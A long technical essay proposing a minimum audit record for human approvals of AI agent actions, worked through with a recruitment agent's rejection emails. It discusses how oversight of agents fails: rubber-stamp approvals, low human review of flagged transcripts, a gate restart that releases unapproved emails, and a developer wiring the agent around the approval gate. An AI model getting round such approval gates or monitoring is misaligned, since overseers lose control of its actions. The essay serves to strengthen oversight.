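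France's highest administrative court later reversed the findings on the three indicators, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. An employer may therefore have a legitimate reason to flag suspiciously fast work, at least in France. But a €15 million fine remained, and the reported reversal didn't extend to the objection about a month of detailed data. An employer would be unwise to treat the ruling as permission to keep every reviewer's timings for any purpose.

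The same CNIL decision includes a reason to record individuals. Several people at Amazon shared one account for the video surveillance software, which CNIL criticised partly because it made it harder to identify who had done what. A log that attributes every approval to "the recruitment team" has the same weakness.

### Three ways to keep the context shown

The context shown to the reviewer is the field most likely to expose the applicant's personal details. The employer could save the whole screen, references that let someone rebuild it, or a copy with the personal details blacked out. The comparison below is inferred from how each method works, because none of the laws or draft standards discussed so far prescribes one.

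| Method | Cost | Exposure | Value as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full snapshot of the approval screen | Little storage, plus software to capture the screen | High, because the log holds a second copy of the data | Strong evidence of what the screen displayed |
| References to stored versions, plus the display template | Version control for every document and template | Lower, because the data stay in one protected store | Good while every version survives and the reconstruction is accurate |
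| Redacted copy | Software or staff time for every review | Lower, though details may still identify someone | Weak if the removed details mattered |

Every snapshot is another copy to protect and eventually delete, which is usually a harder problem than storage. At 300 kilobytes each, 1,000 snapshots a month would take up 300 megabytes. The snapshot for applicant 4471 would contain only a score and two lines of text, much less than the CV in a full trace of the agent's work. If the reviewer had opened the CV, the snapshot would have to include the pages displayed. The software should capture only the approval window, because an image of the whole screen might include the reviewer's private messages.

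With references, the entry might read "summary, version 2; score, version 1; screen template, version 7". An auditor with access to the store could put the three together and see roughly what the reviewer saw. This fails if someone has overwritten the summary, or if the employer had no further reason to keep it and deleted it. Hashes would let the auditor check surviving copies but not recover lost ones. A reconstruction can also be wrong in ways that the references don't reveal, for example if the summary failed to load and the reviewer saw a blank box in its place before approving.

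Redaction may be the worst of the three options as a permanent record. Redacting 1,000 reviews a month by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours, roughly the time the startup spent on its whole installation. Software would take less staff time but would miss some details. Redaction can also remove evidence that an auditor needs. If the screen displayed the applicant's date of birth and the software blacked it out, an auditor looking for age discrimination would not know that the reviewer had seen it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a British police force's face recognition system. Deleting images of people the system had not recognised, to protect their privacy, made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

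For routine rejections, references look like the best default. The employer could test them by having the software take full snapshots of a few randomly chosen reviews, then comparing each snapshot with the version reconstructed from references. Reviewers should know about the snapshots, but not which reviews the software will pick. If 5% of reconstructions were wrong, a sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one error. Redaction is more useful later, when the employer keeps the original and gives a copy to someone who doesn't need the personal details.

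### Numbers in place of names

An auditor can do most checks on reviewers without knowing their names. To find out whether one person approved 400 rejections at six seconds each, the auditor only has to see that the same reviewer made all 400 decisions. The log can identify the recruiter as "R-17", while a separate key links R-17 to a name. Someone who doesn't manage the recruiters, such as the company's data protection officer, should hold the key. If the auditor needs to interview R-17, the keyholder looks up the name and records who asked for it and why.

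The keyholder can also answer some questions without revealing a reviewer's name. The auditor might ask whether R-17 is a real employee, had finished the required training by the day of the decision, and is a different person from R-22. These answers matter because the log itself would not stop an employer from giving a script the identifier R-30 and presenting its decisions as human review.

R-17 should be a random identifier rather than a hash of the recruiter's email address, because anyone with a staff list could hash every address on it and find the match. Even a random identifier gives weak protection in a small team. If only one of five recruiters works on Saturdays, the Saturday approvals reveal who R-17 is. Changing the identifiers every week would make reviewers harder to identify, but it would prevent an auditor without the key from following one reviewer across a month.

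The GDPR still applies to the log even if the key is kept separately. Under the definition quoted by the Court of Justice, a person is identifiable if someone can identify them indirectly, including by an identification number. The employer can do that with the key. Where Article 12(3)(d) applies, a pseudonym would presumably be acceptable only if the authority could also get the key.

Role-based views limit exposure further. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends deriving a separate view for each audience from one common record, and using the same action identifier in every view so that later explanations can be traced to the original event. With the recruitment agent, applicant 4471 might see the date, the purpose and the applicant's own data. A developer fixing a fault would see the tool call and any error, but nothing about the reviewer. The head of recruitment would see weekly figures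 for the team. An auditor would see the full entries with pseudonyms, and ask the keyholder for names where needed.

Firms will find few published designs to copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only nine clearly dealt with privacy or surveillance. That count leaves out any safeguards firms haven't published, and one person did most of the classification.

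### Whether limits can stop a log from becoming surveillance

Critics of detailed logs can argue that an employer will use whatever it records. They might predict that the firm will start logging review latency for an auditor, a manager will notice that one recruiter is slower than the rest, and the firm will set a target by the next appraisal round. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in 21 countries, and 47% said that their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 18% considered the reuse of data a concern for their record-keeping. These results make the critics' prediction plausible, but they don't show how often firms would misuse approval logs, because the survey asked about records of algorithmic systems in general and drew its participants from an online panel.

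Surveillance can also make records less reliable. In the same survey, 23 people said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also discuss "coffee badging", in which employees who must come to the office tap their cards at the door and soon leave. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. A recruiter who knows that fast approvals count against her could similarly open a request, wait three minutes and click "approve" without reading it, leaving a log that appears to show a careful review.

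The reply is that limits on purpose and access can contain the problem. The GDPR requires a firm to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use the data in ways incompatible with them. The employer could state that it keeps review times to check whether oversight works, and that it won't use them to set pay or speed targets. It could then enforce this in software by preventing managers from seeing any individual's times. The survey gives this reply some support, since most respondents who had seen changes in their organisations from record-keeping thought the changes were positive.

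The limits can't be absolute, though, because Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to assign oversight to competent people. An employer could hardly ignore learning that R-17 never read anything before approving it. A workable rule might start with team figures and let the keyholder identify a reviewer only if those figures showed signs of a serious problem. The first response would be extra training or a smaller workload.

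A team's average review time can hide rushed approvals. If recruiters approve 399 rejections in six seconds each and leave one open for two hours over lunch, the average is 24 seconds, four times the usual time. Counting the team's approvals under ten seconds would reveal the rushing without showing anyone's individual times.

The main weakness of the reply is that the employer usually controls the limits as well as the log. An administrator who can block managers from seeing individual times can also restore their access. An outsider should therefore ask for a record of who has looked up reviewers' data, and check whether any of those people also decide the reviewers' pay.

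## The minimum record, field by field

None of the sources so far covers everything an outsider would need to check the review of applicant 4471, but four others come close. *Approval Request and Decision Schema*, a chapter of an online book about agent systems, gives sample records of a request, a decision and its result. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* documents the approval gate in a software tool for agents. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a general architecture for agent systems that includes a record of human decisions. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards.

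In the comparison below, "required" means that an item is mandatory or always present whenever the source's format applies. The override column covers only actions that someone changed, stopped or reversed, because a refusal already counts as a decision.

| Source | Proposed action | Context shown | Reviewer | Decision | Latency | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 12(3), remote biometric identification only | Absent, though input data for a match is required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
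| OpenTelemetry's general conventions | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Claude Code's events | Optional, shortened | Absent | Session's account only | Required | Optional | Interruptions only |
| OWASP requirement 12.4.2 | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Absent, one timestamp | Absent |
| Shahid and colleagues, review profile | Required, at least as a hash | Absent | Required | Required | Can be calculated | Required |
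| Kainan and Hershman, human-in-the-loop version | Required, in session logs | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sharif | Required, as a hash | Optional, as a hash | Optional | Outcome only | Absent | Optional |
| *Approval Request and Decision Schema* | Required | Partial | Required | Required | Absent, one timestamp | Absent |
| Bernstein | Required, as a hash | Required | Absent | Required | Can be calculated | Absent |
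| Sharma and Shah | Required, as a plan | Required | Required | Required | Absent, one timestamp | Required |

Sharma and Shah have the fullest list of what to record about a human decision. It includes the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. But the list is a single sentence in a long proposal, and none of the eleven data objects they define is a human decision, so two firms could follow it and store quite different things.

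Bernstein has the strongest record of what the reviewer saw. Its software computes one hash over the whole approval card, and the gate accepts a decision only if the decision includes the same hash, so nobody could later claim that the card had different text. However, the card's listed fields include the tool's name and a hash of the arguments, but not the arguments themselves. If the card displays only those fields, the log would reliably record what it showed, but the reviewer of applicant 4471 would have to judge the email from the agent's description of it.

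### How the schema is put together

The schema below is a synthesis of these sources, and no standards body has adopted it. It includes a field only if an outsider would need that field to answer one of the seven questions about the review or to trust the answer. The reason, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* explains in general terms, is that a record can settle a yes-or-no question only if the answer depends on what the record contains.

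*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies a similar test to records of decisions in general and arrives at ten questions. The minimum record omits some of them, such as what the decision does not establish and where someone can challenge it. These questions matter to a person who wants to rely on a decision or contest it. An employer should answer them in its letter to the applicant, but an outsider doesn't need the answers to check that a review took place.

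The schema has four linked records: the request, the decision, the execution and any later intervention. They are separate because different software writes them at different times, and nobody should have to reopen an old record to complete it. All four begin with the same five fields.

| Field | Type | Required | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `schema_version` | Text | Always | Recording software | Which definitions apply to this record? |
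| `record_type` | One of five values | Always | Recording software | Which stage does this record cover? |
| `action_id` | Text | Always | Approval gate | Which records belong to the same action? |
| `written_by` | Text | Always | Recording software | Could the agent have written this itself? |
| `prev_hash` | Hash | Always | Log store | Has anyone altered or removed an earlier record? |

The fifth record type is a short one for actions that needed no review. The `action_id` can reuse the tool call's identifier, so an engineer can find the same action in an ordinary trace. Sharif's draft has a field closely equivalent to `written_by`, and that field is mandatory whenever something other than the agent writes the record.

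### The request

The approval gate writes this record when it stops the tool call.

| Field | Type | Required | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `tool` | Text | Always | Approval gate | What did the agent propose? |
| `arguments_ref` | Reference | Always | Approval gate | Where are the exact parameters? |
| `arguments_hash` | Hash | Always | Approval gate | Are the stored parameters the ones the agent proposed? |
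| `rule` | Name and version | Always | Approval gate | Why did this action go to a reviewer? |
| `rule_inputs` | Named values | If the rule used any | Approval gate | Did the gate apply the rule correctly? |
| `created_at` | Timestamp | Always | Approval gate | When did the wait begin? |

Sharif's draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log, which keeps only a hash of the parameters. This protects the applicant, but an outsider also needs to read the text, so the request field includes a reference to the full version in a protected store.

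Many gates will already have that text. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment before it requests approval. Once someone approves, the gate resumes from the saved copy, so the parameters can't change in the meantime. An employer with such a gate could keep the saved copy and put its location in `arguments_ref`.

The record needs the rule's version so that an auditor can tell, months later, whether an email needed approval on the day it was sent. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) also includes the policy version and the approval requirement in its sample decision record.

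The rule's inputs matter most in borderline cases. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72, just under the review threshold of 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both the score and the threshold to find out whether the gate worked as designed. The threshold is in the rule's version, but the score may not be recorded anywhere unless the gate logs it.

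*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan rather than a single tool call. That approval can't cover the exact parameters of an email the agent hasn't written yet. The schema treats an approved plan as a standing permission, so each step taken under it gets the short record described below.

### The decision

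| Field | Type | Required | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `source` | Person, standing permission, rule, model or timeout | Always | Approval gate | Who decided, or what did? |
| `reviewer` | Pseudonym | If a person decided | Approval application | Did the same person make these decisions? |
| `authority` | Role, permission or rule | Always | Approval application or gate | What gave the decider the right to decide? |
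| `context_shown` | References with hashes | If a person decided | Approval application | What did the reviewer see? |
| `delivered_at` | Timestamp | If the request went to a person | Approval application | When could the reviewer first have seen it? |
| `opened_at` | Timestamp or empty | If the request went to a person | Approval application | When did it appear on the reviewer's screen? |
| `decided_at` | Timestamp | Always | Approval application or gate | How long did the decision take? |
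| `decision` | Approved, changed, refused or returned | Always | Approval application or gate | What was the decision? |
| `released_ref` | Reference | If the reviewer changed the action | Approval application | Where is the changed version? |
| `released_hash` | Hash | If approved or changed | Approval application or gate | Exactly what may the system do? |
| `scope` | This action or a named pattern | If a person approved or changed the action | Approval application | Does the approval cover later actions? |

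The `authority` field records the reviewer's role at the time of the review, because a recruiter may later change jobs. *Approval Request and Decision Schema* also stores the role that a request requires. The required role helps software route requests, but the minimum record leaves it out because an auditor can look it up in the relevant version of the rule.

"Returned" means the reviewer asked for more evidence or passed the request to someone else. A second decision record then follows under the same `action_id`.

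If a reviewer rewrites a paragraph of the rejection email, the record needs the rewritten version but not a list of edits. Software can find the edits by comparing the proposed and released versions, provided the employer keeps both. Employers that want more detail can add Shahid and colleagues' override artefact.

The `scope` field distinguishes "approved once" from "approved forever". *Approval Request and Decision Schema* lists the lack of this distinction as a common failure in software. An approval of a pattern should also include an expiry time.

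The context shown takes the most resources to record, but an experiment suggests that it is worth recording. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants reviewing an agent's requests approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log, and 29 with a display designed around the action's consequences. An approval is therefore much better evidence of safety with some screens than with others. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the consequence-based display (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%).

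The chronological log and the consequence display contained the same facts. Their rates of unsafe approval differed by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. So the experiment gives stronger support for recording which facts the reviewer had than for recording how they were laid out. The screen template's version still belongs in the record, because it takes one line and an auditor can't rebuild the screen without it.

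### Four times instead of one latency

A single latency figure mixes the time a request sat unread with the time the reviewer had it open. Four timestamps separate them. For applicant 4471 they might give these gaps:

| Gap | Length | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created to delivered | 0.2 seconds | Delay in the software |
| Delivered to opened | 1.9 seconds | Wait for the reviewer's attention |
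| Opened to decided | 4.1 seconds | The longest the reviewer can have spent on this screen |

The reviewer spent at most 4.1 seconds of the six-second review latency reading the request. Logging when the reviewer opened the request also lets an auditor distinguish a long review from a request that sat unread.

None of the sources in the comparison appears to ask for the time of opening. Some employers won't be able to record it, for example if reviewers approve requests by replying to an email. The field should then be empty, and the auditor can measure only the longer gap from delivery to decision.

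Bulk approval can make the opening time misleading. Suppose the approval screen lists 20 rejections at once, and the reviewer approves them all after a minute. Each record has 60 seconds between opening and decision, so the reading time appears to total 20 minutes, although the reviewer spent an average of three seconds on each. An auditor should look for requests that one reviewer opened at the same moment and count their shared time once.

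Small clock errors also matter when reviews take seconds. The approval application should take the last three times from one server, not from the reviewers' own computers. Sharma and Shah's sample audit event also includes how far off its timestamp might be, in this case 0.8 milliseconds.

### The execution and any later intervention

The component that sends the action to the outside system writes the execution record.

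| Field | Type | Required | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `executed_at` | Timestamp | Whenever the system attempts the action | Sending component | Did the decision come first? |
| `executed_hash` | Hash | Whenever the system attempts the action | Sending component | Did the system carry out what the reviewer approved? |
| `result` | Succeeded, failed or unknown | Whenever the system attempts the action | Sending component | Did the action take effect? |
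| `external_id` | Text | If the outside system issues one | Outside system, copied by the sending component | Which entry in that system's own list is this? |

The sending component has to compute `executed_hash` from the email it actually sends. If it copied the hash from the approval, the two would always match, even after someone had swapped the text.

The `external_id` is the mail server's number for the message. An outsider can use it to match the employer's records with the server's list and find duplicates. If the server is slow to answer and the agent retries, the applicant may get two emails after one approval, and the log would have two execution records with different message numbers. *Approval Request and Decision Schema* handles the same problem with a key that marks repeated attempts as one intended action. A proposed audit architecture, posted as a draft at the IETF, also treats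 the link between authorisation and execution as necessary for auditing agents.

A refused action needs no execution record. If one exists, the gate has failed.

An intervention record is necessary only when someone or something stops, reverses or replaces an action after its release.

| Field | Type | Required | Written by | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `source` | Person, rule or model | For every intervention | Approval application or monitoring software | Who intervened, or what did? |
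| `reviewer` | Pseudonym | If a person intervened | Approval application | Was it the person who had approved the action? |
| `authority` | Role or rule | For every intervention | Approval application or monitoring software | What gave the right to intervene? |
| `kind` | Stopped, reversed or replaced | For every intervention | Approval application or monitoring software | What happened to the action? |
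| `intervened_at` | Timestamp | For every intervention | Approval application or monitoring software | How long did the mistake last? |
| `new_action_id` | Text | If a new action follows | Approval gate | What replaced it? |

The replacement is an action in its own right, so it gets its own request, decision and execution.

### Actions without review, and requests without an answer

A log that contains only human decisions will always make it look as if people reviewed everything. Suppose the gate handles 1,000 proposed rejections in a week. People decide on 200 of them, a standing permission lets 780 through, and 20 requests expire because nobody answers. An outsider who saw only the human decisions would count 200 actions, all of them reviewed, although people reviewed only 20% of the full 1,000.

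The schema therefore requires a short record for every action that passes through the gate without review. It combines the `tool`, `arguments_hash`, `rule` and any `rule_inputs` from the request with the `source`, `authority`, `decision` and `decided_at` from the decision. If the source is a standing permission, `authority` contains the `action_id` of the decision in which a person granted it. An auditor can then count how many emails the agent sent under that one permission. An execution record follows as usual.

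When a request expires, its request record already exists, so the log needs only a decision record with "timeout" as its source. The `decision` field shows whether the gate then blocked or allowed the action. The delivery and opening times show whether the request reached a reviewer and whether anyone opened it.

Formats differ in how they treat an absent reviewer. The Human Escalation Mechanism, another IETF draft, holds the agent in a pending state until a human decision arrives and has rules for when the designated person is unreachable. Sharma and Shah apply a safe default from the firm's policy once the time runs out. Sharif's format has "timeout" as an outcome but defines it as an action that exceeded its time budget, so a slow mail server and an absent recruiter could produce the same value.

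Bernstein also logs approvals that arrive after the deadline, and refuses them. Records of late approvals could help an employer decide how many reviewers it needs, but they aren't part of the minimum because a late approval has no effect on the action.

At half a kilobyte each, a million short records take up about 500 megabytes, but firms with very busy agents may still object to recording every routine action. Sharma and Shah would let firms record only a sample of low-risk actions, if they also log the decision to sample. In the example, an outsider with a one-in-ten sample of the 780 permitted emails could estimate the share reviewed at roughly 18% to 22%. But most individual emails would have no record to check, as with sampled traces.

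### The records for applicant 4471

The example below assumes a rule that a person must approve the rejection of any applicant who scores 20 or more. It also assumes that a colleague finds the applicant's driving licence a week later and replaces the rejection with an invitation. The hashes are invented and shortened.

```json
[
  {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "record_type": "request",
    "action_id": "call_83f2",
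    "written_by": "approval-gate",
    "prev_hash": "sha256:5d0e…",
    "tool": "send_email",
    "arguments_ref": "emails/4471/v1",
    "arguments_hash": "sha256:a41c…",
    "rule": "rejection-review/v4",
    "rule_inputs": { "score": 34 },
    "created_at": "2027-02-09T10:15:00.0Z"
  },
  {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "record_type": "decision",
    "action_id": "call_83f2",
    "written_by": "approval-application",
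    "prev_hash": "sha256:c7b2…",
    "source": "person",
    "reviewer": "R-17",
    "authority": "recruiter",
    "context_shown": [
      { "ref": "summaries/4471/v2", "hash": "sha256:19fe…" },
      { "ref": "scores/4471/v1", "hash": "sha256:e350…" },
      { "ref": "screen-template/v7", "hash": "sha256:77ad…" }
    ],
    "delivered_at": "2027-02-09T10:15:00.2Z",
    "opened_at": "2027-02-09T10:15:02.1Z",
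    "decided_at": "2027-02-09T10:15:06.2Z",
    "decision": "approved",
    "released_hash": "sha256:a41c…",
    "scope": "this_action"
  },
  {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "record_type": "execution",
    "action_id": "call_83f2",
    "written_by": "mail-adapter",
    "prev_hash": "sha256:08d4…",
    "executed_at": "2027-02-09T10:15:07.0Z",
    "executed_hash": "sha256:a41c…",
    "result": "succeeded",
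    "external_id": "msg-550917"
  },
  {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "record_type": "intervention",
    "action_id": "call_83f2",
    "written_by": "approval-application",
    "prev_hash": "sha256:b96f…",
    "source": "person",
    "reviewer": "R-22",
    "authority": "head_of_recruitment",
    "kind": "replaced",
    "intervened_at": "2027-02-16T09:40:12.0Z",
    "new_action_id": "call_91c7"
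  }
]
```

The first three records contain the same hash, `a41c…`, so the email the agent proposed is the one R-17 approved and the mail server received. The CV isn't in `context_shown`, so the approval screen didn't display it. R-17 could still have read it earlier in the recruitment database, and that database's access log might show whether this happened.

Another applicant, with a score of 12, might get the short record:

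```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "record_type": "unreviewed",
  "action_id": "call_90aa",
  "written_by": "approval-gate",
  "prev_hash": "sha256:2e61…",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments_hash": "sha256:f08b…",
  "rule": "rejection-review/v4",
  "rule_inputs": { "score": 12 },
  "source": "standing_permission",
  "authority": "call_6b10",
  "decision": "approved",
  "decided_at": "2027-02-09T10:21:44.0Z"
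}
```

Software that only checks whether the fields exist will miss many mistakes. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three sample records in a different format. The format's ordinary validation caught the 51 that lacked a required top-level section but none of the other 113, which had faults such as empty answers or contradictory dates. Brandes designed the faults, so the proportion means little, but the same weakness would affect this schema. A validator should at least reject empty mandatory fields, a decision dated before its request, and an approval whose hash differs from the proposal's, unless the decision is "changed".

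### Fields that people will argue about

**Written reasons** have the strongest case for inclusion among the fields left out. American courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons supplied later. Brandes draws on this to argue that a record should state the real grounds when the decision is made. If an employer asks R-17 in August why she approved a rejection in February, she can at best reconstruct her reasons.

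Compulsory reasons often explain nothing. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms give reasons when they restrict someone's content. Brandes used a language model to grade 25 such statements, each from a different platform, and then checked its grades. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and platforms differ from recruiters, but a reviewer with 400 emails to review would probably also resort to stock phrases.

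Whether a reviewer must give reasons should depend on the severity of the action. If an employer asks for reasons only when a reviewer refuses or changes an action, approval becomes the quickest way to clear a request, which is the wrong incentive for a safeguard against bad proposals. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) requires nothing from a reviewer for routine reversible steps and a countersignature for medium-impact ones. It requires a named approval with a recorded justification only for actions that are severe, are hard to reverse or affect customers. The design is untested, but the division is sensible.

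Reasons are therefore optional in the minimum record, unless the firm's own review rule requires them. An auditor can tell from the version of the rule when to expect a reason. A job rejection affects the applicant enough that an employer might well require a reason for each one, perhaps chosen from a short list with room for a comment.

**The agent's reasoning** belongs in the record if the reviewer saw it, because it was then part of the context shown. Bernstein's cards, for example, show the agent's stated intent, up to a fixed length. Reasoning the reviewer didn't see can't have influenced them directly. It may help explain why the agent proposed a bad rejection, but it can stay in the agent's own trace, which is easy to find by `action_id`. Sharif's optional hash of the reasoning adds little unless the firm also keeps the text.

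**Risk scores** are less informative than they look. Sharif's optional score, from 0 to 1, is the agent's own assessment. Sharma and Shah warn that a figure such as 0.87 may come from careful calibration, a rule of thumb or a supplier's opinion, and they consider the action that follows from a score more important than the number. The schema has no separate field for a risk score because one that decided whether an action needed review is already in `rule_inputs`, one shown on the screen is already in `context_shown`, and any other had no part in the review.

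**Reviewer training** is relevant to whether R-17 was competent, but copying it into every decision record would repeat the same facts hundreds of times. The keyholder can check a dated training register instead, as long as the employer keeps old entries.

### How small the minimum should be

An ordinary approval needs 25 different fields under this schema. Sharif's draft has 12 mandatory fields and leaves the rest optional so that firms can adopt the format gradually. Supporters of a small minimum can point out that a format doesn't help outsiders if nobody uses it, and that no law yet requires employers to record most of these fields. A startup that has to build an approval screen before it can log an approval may decide that 25 fields are too many.

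The 12 mandatory fields in Sharif's draft don't include the reviewer, the context shown to the reviewer or any override. A firm could follow the draft exactly and have no evidence that a person took part. Because the draft's field for overrides, `human_override`, is optional, its absence from a month of records could mean either that nobody intervened or that the firm doesn't record interventions.

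The number of fields is a poor measure of the work, because software fills in 24 of the 25 and the reviewer supplies only the decision. Most of the values, such as the tool's name and the timestamps, already exist in the gate. `context_shown` and `opened_at` are the hard ones, because the approval screen has to report what it displayed and when.

The argument for a fuller record is that investigators can't recover details that nobody logged. Sharma and Shah's architecture covers the original goal, the chain of delegation and a confidence record with eight components. Solozobov's schema has six groups of properties and three levels of detail, from lightweight to full. In Solozobov's comparison, a simple rule engine fills five of the six groups by design, while agents fill none completely. The comparison is based on analysis rather than measurement, but it suggests that a full record may be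 out of reach for the systems that need one. Sharma and Shah also accept that complete recording isn't always feasible, because it costs money and exposes sensitive data.

The better compromise is probably to keep all the fields and let firms mark the ones they can't fill yet. An employer whose approval screen doesn't report its contents would write "not_recorded" in `context_shown` instead of leaving the field out. An outsider would then know from the first record that the log can't show what reviewers saw, and wouldn't mistake the gap for a fault. Sharma and Shah similarly require a system to declare the responsibilities it doesn't support.

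A firm could write "not_recorded" for years, but it shouldn't then claim to meet the minimum, and a customer or regulator could easily count the gaps. A firm should first fill in the decision source, the times, the hashes that link approval to execution, and the short records for unreviewed actions. These need little new software, and they let an outsider calculate the share of actions reviewed and detect an email swapped after approval.

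Firms don't have to adopt these field names either. Competing formats already exist, including Sharif's draft and *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which has its own audit package for regulators. A firm that uses one of them can add the missing fields and publish a table that maps its field names to the questions they answer. An auditor would still have to learn each firm's table, but wouldn't have to guess what the firm means by "approved".

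## An outside check worked through on one month of records

Suppose the employer adopts this schema, and an outside auditor gets its complete records for March. The employer's data in this example are invented, including the faults the auditor finds. The agent's only actions are emails to applicants, such as rejections, invitations and requests for documents. A person must approve the rejection of anyone who scores 20 or more, and a standing permission covers every other email.

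| Records for March (invented) | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Emails the agent proposed | 10,000 |
| Released without review, with a short record | 8,000 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 2,000 |
| Decisions by a person | 1,960 |
| – approved | 1,862 |
| – refused | 59 |
| – changed | 39 |

The auditor can calculate two headline figures from this table:

- Coverage is the share of requests for review that have a recorded decision: 1,960 / 2,000 = 98%.
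- The approval rate is the share of decisions that are approvals: 1,862 / 1,960 = 95%.

### What coverage of 98% means

Coverage of 98% means that the log has a human decision for 98% of the requests the rule sent to a reviewer. People decided on only 19.6% of all the agent's emails (1,960 of 10,000).

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the rule sends enough rejections to review. The auditor can reapply the rule to the scores in the 8,000 short records, and finds no rejection that should have gone to a reviewer under the rule. But the employer could raise coverage by loosening the rule. If it sent only 1,000 rejections to review and recorded every decision, coverage would be 100%, but people would review about half as many emails as before.

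The 8,000 emails under the standing permission may need more attention than the rest. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result: standing rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or letting a model screen the actions.

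The 40 requests without a decision need an explanation, because the schema requires a decision record even when a request times out. For 33 of them, no email went out, and the April log contains the decisions. The other seven have execution records, so those applicants got emails with no recorded approval. The hash chain is intact, so it is unlikely that anyone deleted the decisions later. The employer traces the seven emails to a restart of the approval gate, which released everything in its queue.

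People who review an agent's work afterwards may see only a small fraction of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of those. That is 0.05% of the flagged transcripts and, by the paper's estimate, at most about 0.0001% of all agent activity.

### What an approval rate of 95% means

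An auditor can't interpret a 95% approval rate without knowing how many of the proposals were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the rate at which reviewers override a system with the system's measured error rate. If 20% of the agent's proposals were wrong, reviewers who refused or changed 5% missed at least three quarters of the errors. If 5% were wrong, they might have caught every error, or they might have refused or changed correct proposals instead.

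Published approval rates come mostly from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so a high approval rate may depend as much on the kind of request as on the reviewer. The 97% excludes actions that never produced a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

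Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Still, this kind of test is much more informative than an approval rate, because the right answer is known.

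People approve agents' code changes less often than their permission prompts. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from agents in popular public projects. Of these, 71.5% were merged, 21.6% were closed without merging and the rest were still open. The merged share was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. In a separate sample, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 83.8% for pull requests made with an agent and 91.0% for those written by people. Given that 91.0% rate for people's work, the recruiters' 95% isn't suspicious by itself.

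None of these figures gives the employer a target. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Missing fields and missing emails

The auditor's software first checks that every required field has a value. In March, 112 decisions have no `opened_at`, because the reviewers approved those requests by replying to an email, which the schema allows.

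*ComplianceAtlas* checks a firm's answers to a compliance questionnaire, not the log itself, and flags answers that suggest a log field is missing. Across all its checks it scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that combines the share of real gaps a tool finds with the share of its findings that are correct (1 is perfect). The test covered only 41 questionnaire items from nine systems. The paper lists only one of those systems as having a gap in its log's structure and gives no separate score for that check, so there is little evidence of how well the check works. The tool would also miss a field that is empty every Saturday if the employer believes the field is being recorded.

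Next, the auditor compares the log with the email server's list of sent emails. The server should have sent 9,901 emails for the released actions (8,000 + 1,862 + 39) and seven more during the restart, for a total of 9,908, but its list has 9,919. The auditor matches the two by message number and finds 11 emails with no log record of any kind. All 11 went out within 18 minutes on 14 March, when a developer testing a new feature had connected the agent directly to the email server.

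If all 11 emails needed approval, coverage would fall only from 98% to 97.5%. A percentage is a poor way to report these emails, which may be the audit's most serious finding because they show that there is a way around the gate.

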